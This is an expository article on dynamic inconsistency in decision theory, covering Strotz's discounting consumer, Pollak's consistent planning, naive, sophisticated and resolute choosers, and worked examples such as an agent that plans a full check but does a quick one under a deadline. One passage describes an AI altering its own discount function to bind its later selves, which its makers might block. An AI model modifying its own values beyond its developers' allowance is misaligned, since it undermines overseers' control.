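# Dynamic inconsistency when an agent's value weights shift between decisions

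## When changing weights make an agent disagree with itself

Dynamic inconsistency, which economists also call time inconsistency, is a conflict between an agent's plan and what the agent prefers when the time comes to carry it out. For example, someone resolves to start saving next month but would rather spend when the month arrives. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, concluded that a person who is free to reconsider a plan will generally not abide by it, even when every expectation behind the plan has proved correct. Economists have since looked for the conflict in savers and dieters, philosophers have argued over what a rational agent should do about it, and the same questions now arise for AI agents.

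The conflict can come from a shift in an agent's value weights, which set how much each value counts in a decision. For example, an agent that values thoroughness and speed must check a piece of work before handing it over. It can run a full check, X, or a quick check, Y. When it plans the job, its weights are 0.7 for thoroughness and 0.3 for speed. Under a deadline, they are 0.3 and 0.7.

| Option | Thoroughness | Speed | Value when planning | Value under the deadline |
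|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full check, X | 10 | 2 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| Quick check, Y | 4 | 8 | 5.2 | 6.8 |

Each value is a weighted sum. For example, when the agent is planning, the value of X is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. So the agent plans a full check but prefers a quick one under the deadline. Suppose also that one unit of money is worth one unit of value under both weightings. Then while planning, the agent would pay up to 2.4 to have X rather than Y, and under the deadline it would pay up to 2.4 to have Y rather than X.

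We can call the agent at these two moments two selves, where a self is the agent at one decision, with the weights it has then. Using this term implies nothing about personal identity, although Strotz wrote that the individual over time is "an infinity of individuals" and that comparing their interests is as hard as comparing those of different people.

A decision tree, a diagram of successive choices and their outcomes, shows which self makes each choice. The smallest useful tree for this agent has two choice points. At the first, the planning self either commits irreversibly to the full check or leaves the matter open. If it leaves the matter open, the deadline self picks X or Y at the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* draws a tree of the same shape for Ulysses, who can have his crew tie him to the mast or sail past the sirens free. If he sails free, a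 later Ulysses, who has heard them sing, decides whether to go home.

### The definition

An agent is dynamically inconsistent when it ranks the same options differently at different times without having learned anything unforeseen. In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) defines preferences over dated payments as time consistent if the agent ranks any two payments with fixed dates the same way, whichever day it ranks them.

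The condition compares how two selves rank the same pair of options. In many experiments, however, people answer all the questions on a single day, so their answers show only one self's preferences. For example, someone may prefer $100 now to $105 next week, but $105 in five weeks to $100 in four. Economists call such preferences non-stationary because the ranking depends on how far off the payments are, not only on the gap between them. These choices alone don't establish that the person will disagree with a later self. That follows if preferences are also time invariant, meaning that the later self will view payments a given distance away just as today's self does. Halevy proves that any two of the three properties (stationarity, time invariance and time consistency) imply the third. Millner and Heal (2018) distinguish the same three properties and argue that empirical tests on households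 use too restrictive a definition of time consistency.

Halevy also ran the experiment that the definition requires. Students at the University of British Columbia chose between a payment and a later one a week after it, once with the earlier payment due that day and once with it due four or five weeks ahead. When that later date came, they chose again. More than half of the 176 students in the analysis were time consistent. About half of the others had stationary preferences, so the usual one-day test would not have detected their inconsistency. The agent with the deadline could be a similar case. Its weights change because its circumstances change, so it need not have a special preference for whatever is immediate.

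### Changes of mind without disagreement

Many agents drop their plans without being dynamically inconsistent. The simplest reason is that they learn something new. Suppose the agent finds out on the day that a colleague has already done much of the checking, so a full check now scores only 5 for thoroughness. With the planning weights, X falls to 4.1 while Y stays at 5.2. The agent switches to the quick check because the scores have changed, not the weights, and it would have planned the quick check from the start if it had known about the colleague's work.

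Random choice can also look like a reversal. Suppose an agent picks X over Y six times in ten, both when it plans and when it acts, as if each choice were an independent draw. It will plan X and do Y 24 percent of the time, and plan Y and do X another 24 percent. It departs from almost half its plans, even though no later ranking contradicts an earlier one.

*Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) shows that reversals can run mostly in one direction even when nobody disagrees with themselves. It uses a well-known experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, in which about 50 percent of people chose a healthy snack a week in advance and only about 20 percent did so on the day. The paper reproduces these figures with people whose preferences are consistent. On the day, each person has a 20 percent chance of feeling gorged, in which case the healthy snack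 is better by 5 units; otherwise the unhealthy one is better by 1. Someone who does not yet know whether they will feel gorged should pick the healthy snack, since its expected advantage (0.2 × 5) is larger than that of the unhealthy one (0.8 × 1). If 38 percent of people are in that position and the rest already know, about half choose the healthy snack in advance, 20 percent choose it on the day, and every switch is towards the unhealthy snack.

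Strack and Taubinsky's general result is that when the choice is between two options, or when preferences over a range have a single peak, the data rule out a consistent agent only if the later ranking reverses the earlier one with certainty. They know of no study of revised choices that has found this. Such data also leave the degree of inconsistency uncertain. In another of their examples, an agent plans to do half of a task in the earlier of two periods but does 45 percent of it on average when that period comes. The usual measure of present bias (extra weight on whatever is immediate) equals 1 when there is no bias and falls as the bias grows. Depending on what the agent learns in between and how steeply the cost of effort rises, the same data yield estimates anywhere from 0.15 to 8.17.

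Strack and Taubinsky find that an outsider can still use prices to measure inconsistency if the value of some good, such as money far in the future, does not change between the two dates and the agent does not expect it to. If money is such a good, as in the example, the price a consistent agent would pay for one option over another should equal the average of the prices it will offer later. The snack eaters meet this condition. Those who do not know how the day will go would pay 0.2 in advance for the healthy option, and their later prices average 0.2. The agent with the deadline offers 2.4 for X when it plans but always offers 2.4 for Y when it acts, and no information it could have expected would explain the change.

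### Whose situation the weights belong to

The case most troublesome to tell apart from dynamic inconsistency is one where a weight does vary, but with the situation in which an outcome is enjoyed. For example, an umbrella is worth more in rain. A person who leaves it at home on a dry morning and wants it in a downpour doesn't disagree with their earlier self, because that morning they would have readily agreed that an umbrella is worth having in rain.

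Strotz illustrated this distinction with a glass of champagne. The weight he gives to drinking it next September 26 may depend on how far away that date is, or on the fact that it is his birthday. If only the birthday matters, the weight stays the same as September approaches, because the birthday is a feature of the outcome. If distance matters, the weight will probably rise, because distance depends on when he is choosing, and he will later value the same glass on the same evening more than he did before.

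The numbers for X and Y fit either reading, but the two readings lead to different behaviour. Suppose that 0.3 and 0.7 are the right weights for any work done under a deadline, no matter who is judging or when. Then a planning self that knows a deadline is coming will apply those weights immediately, value X at 4.4 and Y at 6.8, and plan the quick check, and the agent will not later disagree with that plan. Dynamic inconsistency arises only if the planning self foresees the deadline correctly in every detail and still applies 0.7 and 0.3.

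The test is therefore whether the earlier self, foreseeing the situation exactly, would want the later self to choose as it will. If so, the selves agree, however different their choices look from outside. If not, they disagree, provided the later self is acting on its own ranking and has not simply made a mistake. The colleague's help, the snack and the umbrella pass this test, but the full check fails it.

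An example in Schwarz's *Time consistency and stationarity* shows why the test has to compare whole sequences of days. Someone likes an occasional glass of wine, but not two days running. They had none yesterday, so they want wine today. They expect to have some in nine days, so they want none in ten. When the tenth day comes, they don't want wine that day, and a record that listed only "wine today" would show a reversal. But they still hold the same views about having wine after a day without it and after a day with it.

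An agent with weights of the umbrella kind can still choose badly if it forecasts them badly. Bushong (2024), in *Choice over Time*, sets out the standard account of this error, which economists call projection bias. People know that a coat will be worth more to them in the cold, but they underestimate how much more. A later self may then overturn the plan, as the earlier self would have wanted. Krügel and Uhl point out that economists use the term dynamic inconsistency for both this forecasting error and present bias. The definition used here covers only present bias.

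According to *The Behavioral Economics of Intrapersonal Conflict* (2021), economists usually treat the planner's preferences as the true ones when the conflict comes from a pull towards immediate gratification, but the consumer's when preferences depend on the person's state. The disagreement alone doesn't show which self is right. The deadline self may be panicking, or the planning self may have underestimated how much speed would matter.

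### Why no fixed weights fit both choices

No single compromise set of weights can yield X on one occasion and Y on the other. Let the weight on thoroughness be *w* and the weight on speed 1 − *w*. The full check (X) is then worth 2 + 8*w* and the quick check (Y) 8 − 4*w*, so X scores higher exactly when *w* is above one half. The plan to do X requires *w* to be above one half, but the later choice of Y requires it to be below. The same is true if the weights don't have to add up to 1, because X still scores higher only if thoroughness has the larger weight.

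At a weight of exactly one half, the options tie at 6, so an agent would be indifferent and could plan one and do the other without contradiction. That agent would give up nothing to swap one option for the other, whereas each self here would give up as much as 2.4 to get the option it prefers.

The same algebra shows that a shift in weights need not make the two selves disagree about any given pair. Had the deadline moved the weight on thoroughness only from 0.7 to 0.55, both selves would have chosen the full check, X. They would still have disagreed about other options, such as a middling check scoring 6 on thoroughness and 8 on the other value, which the planning self ranks below X (6.6 against 7.6) and the later self ranks above it (6.9 against 6.4). *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) identifies conditions, for plans to consume a single good, under which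 an agent whose tastes change never revises its plan and can be represented by unchanging preferences. An agent that strictly prefers X at one time and Y at another cannot be represented that way.

Redefining the outcomes can also save the fixed description. If "a full check, as judged when planning" and "a full check, as judged under the deadline" count as different outcomes, one unchanging table of values can fit both choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the problem with this move: with enough freedom in describing outcomes, any behaviour counts as consistent, and the theory no longer sets a standard that an agent could fail. Here the move would also hide the disagreement between the planning self and the deadline self. The planning self has a view about what should happen under the deadline, and relabelling the outcomes does not make the deadline self agree with it.

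A series of choices can leave an agent worse off without showing that the agent disagrees with itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) retells John Broome's version of the story of Abraham, who must either obey God or save his son. For him, neither option is better, and the two are not equally good. He can reasonably set out for the mountain and then turn back at its foot, but he ends up worse off than if he had stayed at home, because his son no longer trusts him. His ranking of the options has not reversed; he has no settled weights for the two values, whereas the agent with the deadline has definite weights at each decision.

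### What the agent can do about it

What the agent ends up doing depends largely on how it deals with its later selves. A naive agent follows the plan that looks best now, without foreseeing that later selves will depart from it. A sophisticated agent predicts what its later selves will do and chooses the best option given that prediction. A resolute agent adopts the best plan and keeps to it, even when its later weights favour departing from it.

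Two predictions about agents with shifting weights, whether people or AI systems, depend on these differences. The first is that such an agent will bind its later selves, as Ulysses did, by removing or penalising their options so that they do what the present self wants. The planning self has a motive to do this, since it values the full check 2.4 more than the quick check it will otherwise get. But binding may have a downside, and an agent unsure of what will happen that day has a reason to keep its options open. The second prediction is that outsiders can exploit the agent through a sequential money pump, a series of offers that are each acceptable when made but together leave it with a sure and avoidable loss. Each self will pay to move from the other's favoured option to its own. Whether a trader can collect from both depends on what the agent foresees and whether it can commit itself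 before the offers come.

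## Strotz's consumer: a plan revised every day

Strotz analysed an agent with a single value, consumption, whose weight depends on when it occurs. His consumer has a fixed stock that earns no interest and must be used up by a known date. Nothing unexpected happens, so if the consumer abandons a plan, new information cannot be the reason.

To judge a plan, the consumer multiplies the utility *u* of each day's consumption by a weight and adds up the results. The weights come from a discount function, λ, which gives the weight on a benefit according to how far in the future it lies. On day τ, a benefit on day *t* lies *t* − τ days ahead. So the consumer chooses the daily amounts *C*(*t*) for which the sum of

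λ(*t* − τ) × *u*(*C*(*t*))

over the remaining days is largest. The weight on the present day, λ(0), is 1. (Strotz used continuous time, with an integral in place of the sum.) As time passes, λ keeps its shape but moves forward with the present date. A given Friday is four days off on Monday and three days off on Tuesday, so its weight changes from λ(4) to λ(3).

### Today's plan and tomorrow's

On the first day, τ is 0, and the best plan makes λ(*t*) × *u*′(*C*(*t*)) the same for every day. Here *u*′ is marginal utility, the extra utility from consuming a little more. If the product differed between two days, the consumer could improve the plan by moving some consumption to the day where it was higher.

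Suppose the sailor has 66 units of water for three days and utility is logarithmic, so marginal utility is 1/*C*. The best plan divides the water in proportion to the weights. With the discount function λ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *t*), the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so the sailor plans to use 36 units today, 18 tomorrow and 12 the day after.

The next day, τ is 1 and 30 units are left. The best plan now makes λ(*t* − 1) × *u*′(*C*(*t*)) the same for both remaining days. Their weights are 1 and 1/2, so the sailor uses 20 units and leaves 10, instead of the planned 18 and 12.

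How the consumer divides water between two neighbouring future days, *t* and *t* + 1, depends on the ratio of their weights. This ratio is λ(*t* + 1)/λ(*t*) on day 0 and λ(*t* + 1 − τ)/λ(*t* − τ) on day τ. The two plans always agree only if these ratios are equal for every τ up to *t*. When τ = *t*, the second ratio is λ(1)/λ(0), which equals λ(1) because λ(0) = 1. So each extra day of delay must multiply the weight by the same number, *k* = λ(1), and the discount function must be λ(*t*) = *k*ᵗ.

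This is exponential discounting, which Strotz called the harmony case. It also guarantees agreement, because the ratio between neighbouring days is then *k* no matter when the consumer looks at them. If *k* is 1/2 and the sailor starts with 70 units, the plan is 40, 20 and 10. On the second day 30 units are left, and the sailor divides them into 20 and 10, as planned. The result holds for any utility function, not just logarithmic utility, and for several goods at once, as long as the present date affects only the discount function.

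In the harmony case, where discounting is exponential, it makes no difference whether an agent is naive, sophisticated or resolute. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that all three follow the same optimal policies in the decision problems used in reinforcement learning, which trains programs through rewards.

### A reversal between Monday and Tuesday

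*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) illustrates the conflict with a single choice. An agent with the discount function 1/(1 + *t*) knows on Monday that it will have to choose on Tuesday between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday, the 16 is one day away and worth 1/2 × 16 = 8, while the 30 is two days away and worth 1/3 × 30 = 10, so the agent wants its Tuesday self to wait. On Tuesday, the 16 is worth 16 and the 30 is worth 1/2 × 30 = 15, so the agent takes the 16.

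The choice reverses because Tuesday counts 1.5 times as much as Wednesday when seen from Monday, but twice as much when it arrives. The larger payment is 1.875 times the smaller, which lies between these two ratios. If the larger payment were 40 instead of 30, both selves would wait.

The function 1/(1 + *t*) is the simplest hyperbolic discount function. Its weights fall steeply at first and then more gradually. Economists often use a simpler approximation, quasi-hyperbolic or beta-delta discounting, with weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. The δ is an ordinary exponential factor, and a β below 1 adds present bias by reducing the weight of everything that isn't immediate. Two future days therefore keep the same relative weight until the nearer one becomes today. The table compares the three forms on the same pair of payments.

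| Discount function | 16 on Tuesday, seen from Monday | 30 on Wednesday, seen from Monday | 16, seen on Tuesday | 30 on Wednesday, seen from Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + *t*) | 8 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 1/2, δ = 1 | 8 | 15 | 16 | 15 |
| Exponential, *k* = 1/2 | 8 | 7.5 | 16 | 15 |

On Tuesday all three agents value the payments identically. Only the exponential one already preferred the 16 on Monday.

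Strotz saw no reason why people would naturally discount exponentially. He supposed that most of us are born overvaluing whatever is close in time, and that parents and social pressure teach us to plan as if we discounted at a constant rate. He supported this hypothesis with everyday observation, not experiments. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that Samuelson, who introduced exponential discounting into economics in 1937, called his own assumptions arbitrary.

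### Consumers who don't foresee the change

A naive consumer, whom Strotz called a spendthrift, makes a new plan every day and carries out only its first day. Replanning this way can lose much more than a few units of water. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent that can collect a single reward at any step: 1/2 at the first, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. It values rewards at the current step and the next one equally, and ignores everything later. At the first step it waits, planning to collect 2/3 at the second. At the second it waits for 3/4, and it keeps waiting like this without ever collecting anything. Many game-playing programs also look a fixed number of moves ahead, but Lattimore and Hutter think this seldom causes them problems, presumably because few games have rewards that follow this pattern.

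A naive saver can also look consistent from outside. Borissov, Pakhnin and Wendner (2021), in *The Neoclassical Growth Model with Time-Inconsistent Decision Making and Perfect Foresight*, consider an infinitely lived saver with logarithmic utility and beta-delta discounting. If β is 0.5 and δ is 0.9, then by their formula the saver spends about 18 percent of total wealth this year and plans to spend only 10 percent of what remains in each later year. Next year, though, the saver spends 18 percent again. An exponential saver with a yearly factor of about 0.82 would plan to spend these same amounts and then do so, so someone who saw only the spending couldn't tell the two apart. For a standard family of utility functions, Borissov and colleagues prove that savers who foresee prices correctly but not their own changes of mind can look like exponential savers only if utility is logarithmic or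 the interest rate is constant.

### Binding later selves

According to Strotz, a consumer who does foresee the change can respond in two ways. One is precommitment, which means binding the later self, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty. One of his examples was his own choice to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. Others include insurance policies, Christmas savings clubs and joining the army.

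Strotz thought the real puzzle was why people don't bind themselves more often. His answer was that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, so they will also give something up to keep their options open. The Monday example shows how little uncertainty it takes to outweigh the motive to bind. Suppose the agent has a chance *p* of learning on Tuesday that the Wednesday payment is not coming. If it has bound itself to wait, it then gets nothing, while a free agent takes the 16 either way. Seen from Monday, binding is worth 10 × (1 − *p*) and staying free is worth 8, so binding is better only if *p* is below one in five.

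An AI agent might be able to bind itself by changing its own preferences. Miller and Yampolskiy describe one that replaces 1/(1 + *t*) with 1/(1 + *t* + *m*), where *m* is the time since it made the change. If it does this on Monday, then on Tuesday it gives Tuesday a weight of 1/2 and Wednesday a weight of 1/3, so it waits for the 30. The change ties each weight to a fixed date, so the weights no longer shift as time passes. But Miller and Yampolskiy note that an agent might not do this, for example because its makers have blocked such changes or because it has other ways to constrain its later selves.

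### Consistent planning and Pollak's correction

The other response is consistent planning, a form of sophisticated choice without binding, in which the consumer picks the best plan among those that later selves will follow. Strotz concluded that the consumer should replace the true discount function with an exponential one that falls at the same rate at the present moment. If the true function is 1/(1 + *t*), with *t* in days, the exponential one falls by about 63 percent with each day of delay.

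Pollak (1968) showed in *Consistent Planning* that this is the wrong plan. Strotz's derivation fixes the total that each self consumes during its brief turn, so each self chooses only how to spread that total over the turn and not how much to leave for later selves, which is the main decision. The error can be large. With logarithmic utility, the discount function 1/(1 + *t*) and ten days to go, the sailor following Strotz's rule starts by using water at a rate of about 100 percent of the stock per day, while the correct rate is about 42 percent.

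In *A Simple Solution to the Strotz Consistency Problem*, Encarnacion describes Pollak's method, a form of backward induction. It begins at the last decision and finds the best use of whatever stock might be left by then. It then finds the best choice at the decision before, given what the last self will do, and so on back to the present. To get a plan for continuous time, Pollak let the number of decisions grow without limit. Encarnacion objects that the method assumes later selves are constrained, and that if they were, nobody would need consistent planning. But the method only predicts what later selves will do, and each is free to use the stock it receives however it likes best.

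Surprisingly, when the sailor with 66 units follows this method, he uses the same amounts as the naive sailor, 36, 20 and 10. The first-day self knows that the second-day self will use two thirds of whatever is left, *R*, and leave one third. It therefore values leaving *R* at 1/2 × ln(2*R*/3) + 1/3 × ln(*R*/3), which equals 5/6 × ln *R* plus a constant, so the best amount to use on the first day is 66/(1 + 5/6) = 36. The first-day self would prefer a different division of the remaining water, but the loss from this is the same however much it leaves, so foreseeing it gives no reason to leave more or less.

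Pollak proved that naive and sophisticated consumers behave alike under logarithmic utility, whatever the discount function. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, extend the result to utility functions of the form *c*^(1 − θ)/(1 − θ), where θ measures how fast marginal utility falls and θ = 1 is the logarithmic case. In every period, the sophisticated consumer saves at least as large a share of its wealth as the naive one if θ is above 1, and at most as large a share if θ is below 1. Both results hold whether the consumer is biased towards the present or the future.

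For the sailor, the difference is slight. With θ = 2, the naive sailor uses 28.89 units on the first day and the sophisticated one 28.85. With θ = 1/2, they use 48.5 and 48.7. In a simulated life cycle with θ = 2, Groneck and colleagues find that sophisticated agents consume 0.8 percent less than naive ones at the start and 1.4 percent more at the end; with θ = 1/2 the gaps are much larger. So making people aware of their inconsistency will not always make them save more. The result can fail, even for logarithmic utility, if future income is risky or the agent can't borrow freely, because the share the later self spends then depends on how much the agent leaves.

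Foresight can matter a lot outside savings problems. In another example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can take a reward that its first self values at 8, or pass the choice to its second self. The second self then picks between outcomes that the first self values at 9 and 5, and it prefers the one the first self values at 5. A naive agent passes the choice on, expecting 9, and gets 5, while a sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the 8. An agent that could bind its second self to the better outcome, as judged by the first self, would get 9.

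Backward induction starts from the last decision, and the agent that waits forever has none. Lattimore and Hutter find two consistent plans for it, meaning plans that no self would want to depart from given what the others do: collect at the first odd-numbered step, or collect at the first even-numbered one. Continuous time adds a further difficulty, because there is always another moment between any two, so no self has an immediate successor. Ekeland and Lazrak (2008), in *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*, handle this by letting each self control a short period and then shrinking that period towards zero. They too find many consistent plans in a model of economic growth, since successive governments cannot coordinate on what to expect from one another. A sophisticated agent may therefore know all its later weights and still not know what its later selves will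 do.

### From dates to values

Exponential discounting is one way to meet a more general condition for consistent plans. Lattimore and Hutter let the agent use any list of weights over dates and change the list at each step. They prove that its plans agree in every environment exactly when each new list is a multiple of the first over the remaining dates. Strotz had reached the same requirement for his own model. When weights depend only on delay, exponential discounting is the only kind that keeps plans consistent. *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner* (Tyson, 2007) also shows this. Weights that depend on the calendar date can meet the condition in other ways. For example, an agent that values all dates before a fixed date equally and ignores later ones is consistent, but an agent that always looks two steps ahead is not.

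The same condition applies to values as to dates. Suppose an earlier self gives two values the positive weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, and a later self gives them the positive weights *v*₁ and *v*₂. If the later weights are a positive multiple of the earlier ones, every option's total changes by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. Otherwise, the two selves rank some options differently. For example, let option A score *w*₂ more than option B on the first value and *w*₁ less on the second. The earlier self is indifferent between them, because *w*₁*w*₂ − *w*₂*w*₁ = 0. The later self is indifferent only if *v*₁*w*₂ = *v*₂*w*₁, that is, if *v*₁/*v*₂ = *w*₁/*w*₂. Lattimore and Hutter use the same argument for a choice between rewards on two dates.

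The agent that plans a full check and then prefers a quick one fails this test. Its planning weights (0.7 on thoroughness and 0.3 on speed) can't be multiplied by a single number to get its deadline weights (0.3 and 0.7), because thoroughness would need a factor of 3/7 and speed a factor of 7/3. The planning self will give up as many as 7/3 points of speed for a point of thoroughness, but the deadline self will give up only 3/7, so they disagree about any exchange at a rate between those two. They disagree about the full and quick checks because choosing the full one means giving up six points of speed for six of thoroughness, a rate of one to one.

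The condition covers everything the agent cares about, including money. Suppose stress doubled the weights on thoroughness and speed but left the weight on money unchanged. The agent would still prefer the full check to the quick one, but it would now pay up to 4.8 more for it instead of 2.4. If the full check cost 3 more, the agent would buy it under stress but not otherwise.

Small departures from the condition do little harm in a single choice. If the weight on thoroughness slips from 0.7 to 0.69 and the weight on speed rises to match, the planning self loses at most 0.2 from the later self's choice when options score between 0 and 10 on each value. Lattimore and Hutter prove a similar bound for whole sequences of choices: the first self's loss is no greater than the sum of the changes in the weights, apart from a small allowance for the distant future. Many small changes can therefore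 add up.

### The clock and the situation

Strotz's consumer can work out what weights a later self will use, because they are today's weights moved forward. The same is true of an agent that discounts some values faster than others. But an agent whose weights depend on its situation also has to predict the situation. For example, if the chance of a deadline is one in four, the planning self loses 0.6 on average by leaving the matter open, instead of 2.4, and it should not give up more than 0.6 to bind itself. *Here, there and everywhere* (2026), which studies inconsistency that depends on both an agent's state and time, still looks for a plan that no self wants to depart from, but the plan has to hold up after every possible history, not just on every date.

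The agent may also be able to prevent the change in weights. Strotz's consumer can't, because the change comes with the passage of time, but someone who starts the job early may finish it before pressure from the deadline changes their weights. This differs from binding because it keeps a self with the deadline's weights from ever making the decision, rather than taking options away from that self.

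Other people can influence the weights too. A seller can only choose when to offer Strotz's consumer the benefits and when to ask for payment. Strotz mentions used cars sold with no down payment and nothing due for two months, and the US Army's practice of giving volunteers a furlough that began the day they enlisted. A client who prefers the quick check can set the deadline for the agent that checks work.

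## Hammond's potential addict: three ways to choose

Sometimes an agent's own choice changes its weights. The economist Peter Hammond gave the example of a potential addict in 1976, and Lotito works through it in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. A person is deciding whether to try a drug. They would most like to take it while it is harmless and then stop. The next best outcome is never to start, and the worst is to become an addict. But they know for certain that if they start, they will become addicted and prefer to continue.

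The decision tree has two choice points. The person first chooses whether to start taking the drug. If they start, they then choose whether to stop or continue. A shift in value weights is enough to produce Hammond's preferences. Suppose the person cares only about pleasure and health, and taking the drug raises the weight they place on pleasure from 0.3 to 0.8.

| Outcome | Pleasure | Health | Value before starting | Value after starting |
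|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try the drug and stop | 5 | 9 | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| Abstain | 0 | 10 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Become an addict | 10 | 0 | 3.0 | 8.0 |

A naive chooser starts, meaning to stop, but becomes an addict, the outcome they originally ranked last. A sophisticated chooser foresees that they would not stop, which leaves a choice between abstaining and addiction, so they abstain. A resolute chooser starts, planning to stop, and does stop, although by then they would rather continue.

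The sophisticated and resolute choosers both do what they planned. According to Lotito, Hammond's analysis covers any reversal of preferences, whether caused by the passage of time, as with Strotz's consumer, or by the agent's own actions.

With the numbers in the table, both selves rank trying and stopping above abstaining, so the sophisticated chooser ends up with a dominated outcome. Hammond's story does not require that ranking, because an addict might wish they had never started. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) gives a milder example in which the ranking is explicit. Someone on a coffee break wants to watch one episode of a television show, but after watching it they will want a second. At every moment they prefer one episode to none, yet if they are sophisticated they watch none. The paper describes this as a form of precommitment in which the person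 gives up the first episode to avoid the second, when they could have watched the first and resisted the temptation to continue.

### Paying to secure the full check

The same exercise works for the agent that plans a full check, X, but prefers a quick one, Y, under a deadline. Suppose that while planning, it can either accept an arrangement that forces it to do the full check, which reduces its payoff by 1, or leave the choice open with no reduction.

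A naive agent sees no reason to give up 1 unit of value to commit in advance, because it expects to do the full check anyway and values that at 7.6 without the commitment and 6.6 with it. When the deadline arrives, it does the quick check instead. A sophisticated agent knows it will do the quick check unless it commits. While planning, it values the quick check at only 5.2, so it commits and gets X minus 1, which it values at 6.6. A resolute agent does the full check without giving up anything.

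| Chooser | What the agent gets | Value when planning | Value under the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Y | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| Sophisticated | X minus 1 | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Resolute | X | 7.6 | 4.4 |

X dominates X minus 1, since the planning self prefers it by 7.6 to 6.6 and the deadline self by 4.4 to 3.4. The agent could also have reached X, because only its own later preference stood in the way. The naive agent's outcome is not dominated, because the deadline self likes Y best. Naivety is still the worse policy for the planning self, which values Y at 1.4 less than X minus 1, so avoiding dominated outcomes and serving the planning self are different aims. If the arrangement cost 3 instead of 1, the sophisticated agent would not buy it and would end up with Y, like the naive agent.

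### Backward induction among selves

Pollak's method for the consumer works on any decision tree with a finite number of choices. It starts at the last choice points and works back, deleting every option except the one that the self there ranks highest. At every step, the self that is choosing uses its own weights, even for outcomes that later selves will bring about. The deadline self picks the quick check because it values it at 6.8. The planning self values the quick check at 5.2, so it should compare 5.2 with the 6.6 it gets by binding. If it used the deadline self's 6.8 instead, it would wrongly choose not to bind.

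Ties need a further rule. Suppose the deadline moved the weight on thoroughness only to one half, so that the later self valued both checks at 6. Its preferences would then not settle which check it does, and the planning self would not know whether binding was worth paying for. One common rule is that an indifferent self does what the earlier self wants. With this rule, the agent pays nothing and does the full check. If indifferent selves did the opposite, it would pay 1 to bind itself.

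With infinitely many options, a tie can leave the agent without any consistent plan. Suppose the planning self can set a penalty of any size for doing the quick check, with a setup loss equal to a quarter of the penalty. The deadline self prefers the quick check by 2.4, so any larger penalty makes it do the full check. At 2.4 it is indifferent. If it then does the quick check, there is no best penalty, because 2.4 is too small and, for any larger penalty, a slightly smaller one would also work with less setup loss. If it instead breaks the tie in the planning self's favor, the agent sets a penalty of 2.4, with a setup loss of 0.6. But when there are several earlier selves, they may want the same tie broken differently.

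Peleg and Yaari published an example in 1973 in which no consistent plan exists. Building on it, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, showed that Strotz's model may not be well defined when there are infinitely many choices. They proposed an approximation that is always well defined and that no choice data could distinguish from the original. There can also be more than one consistent plan, even with few decisions. Selden and Wei note that in their three-period consumer model, the naive plan is always unique but the sophisticated one may not be.

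### Foreseeing only part of the change

Many agents probably fall between the naive and the sophisticated. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, mention someone who knows their later selves will be biased towards the present but underestimates by how much. They think people show elements of both types: some sign up for alcohol clinics, which only makes sense if they expect to be tempted, while others repeatedly fail to quit smoking but predict they will have the willpower tomorrow.

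If the agent can bind itself only through the fixed arrangement, at a loss of 1, partial foresight has the same effect as either full foresight or none. Under the deadline, the agent does the full check only if its weight on thoroughness is above one half. If it expects a weight of 0.55, it thinks it will do the full check, so it doesn't bind itself and ends up doing the quick one, as it would with no foresight. If it expects 0.45, it binds itself, as it would with full foresight, and its error does no harm.

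When the agent must decide how strongly to bind itself, partial foresight can be worse than none. Suppose it expects a weight of 0.4 on thoroughness instead of the true 0.3. It then predicts that it will prefer the quick check by only 1.2. To be safe, it sets a penalty of 1.6 on the quick check, and arranging this lowers its payoff by 0.4. At the deadline, it prefers the quick check by 2.4, so it does the quick check and incurs the penalty. It ends up with Y minus 2, which the planning self values at 3.2, whereas a naive agent gets Y without any deduction.

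### Does foresight always help?

Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, compare naive and sophisticated agents across all tasks of a very general kind. They represent a task as a network of points joined by one-way steps, each with a cost, and the agent has to get from the start to the goal. Wherever the agent is, the next step seems *b* times as costly as it really is, where *b* is greater than 1. A sophisticated agent at point *u* moves to the point *v* that minimises

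*b* × *c*(*u*, *v*) + *C*(*v*)

where *c*(*u*, *v*) is the cost of the step and *C*(*v*) is what its later selves will actually spend from there. A naive agent replaces *C*(*v*) with the lowest cost possible from *v*, because it expects its later selves to be free of bias.

For example, suppose *b* is 2 and a job costs 1 today, 1.5 tomorrow and 2.25 the day after, which is the last day it can be done. Doing the job today feels like a cost of 2. A naive agent waits because it expects to do the job tomorrow at a cost of 1.5. Tomorrow, doing the job feels like a cost of 3, so the agent waits again and does it on the last day at a cost of 2.25. A sophisticated agent knows that if it waits, it will end up doing the job at a cost of 2.25, so it does the job today. If the cost keeps rising by half each day and the agent can put the job off for up to ten days, the naive agent's cost is about 58,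 while the sophisticated agent's is still 1.

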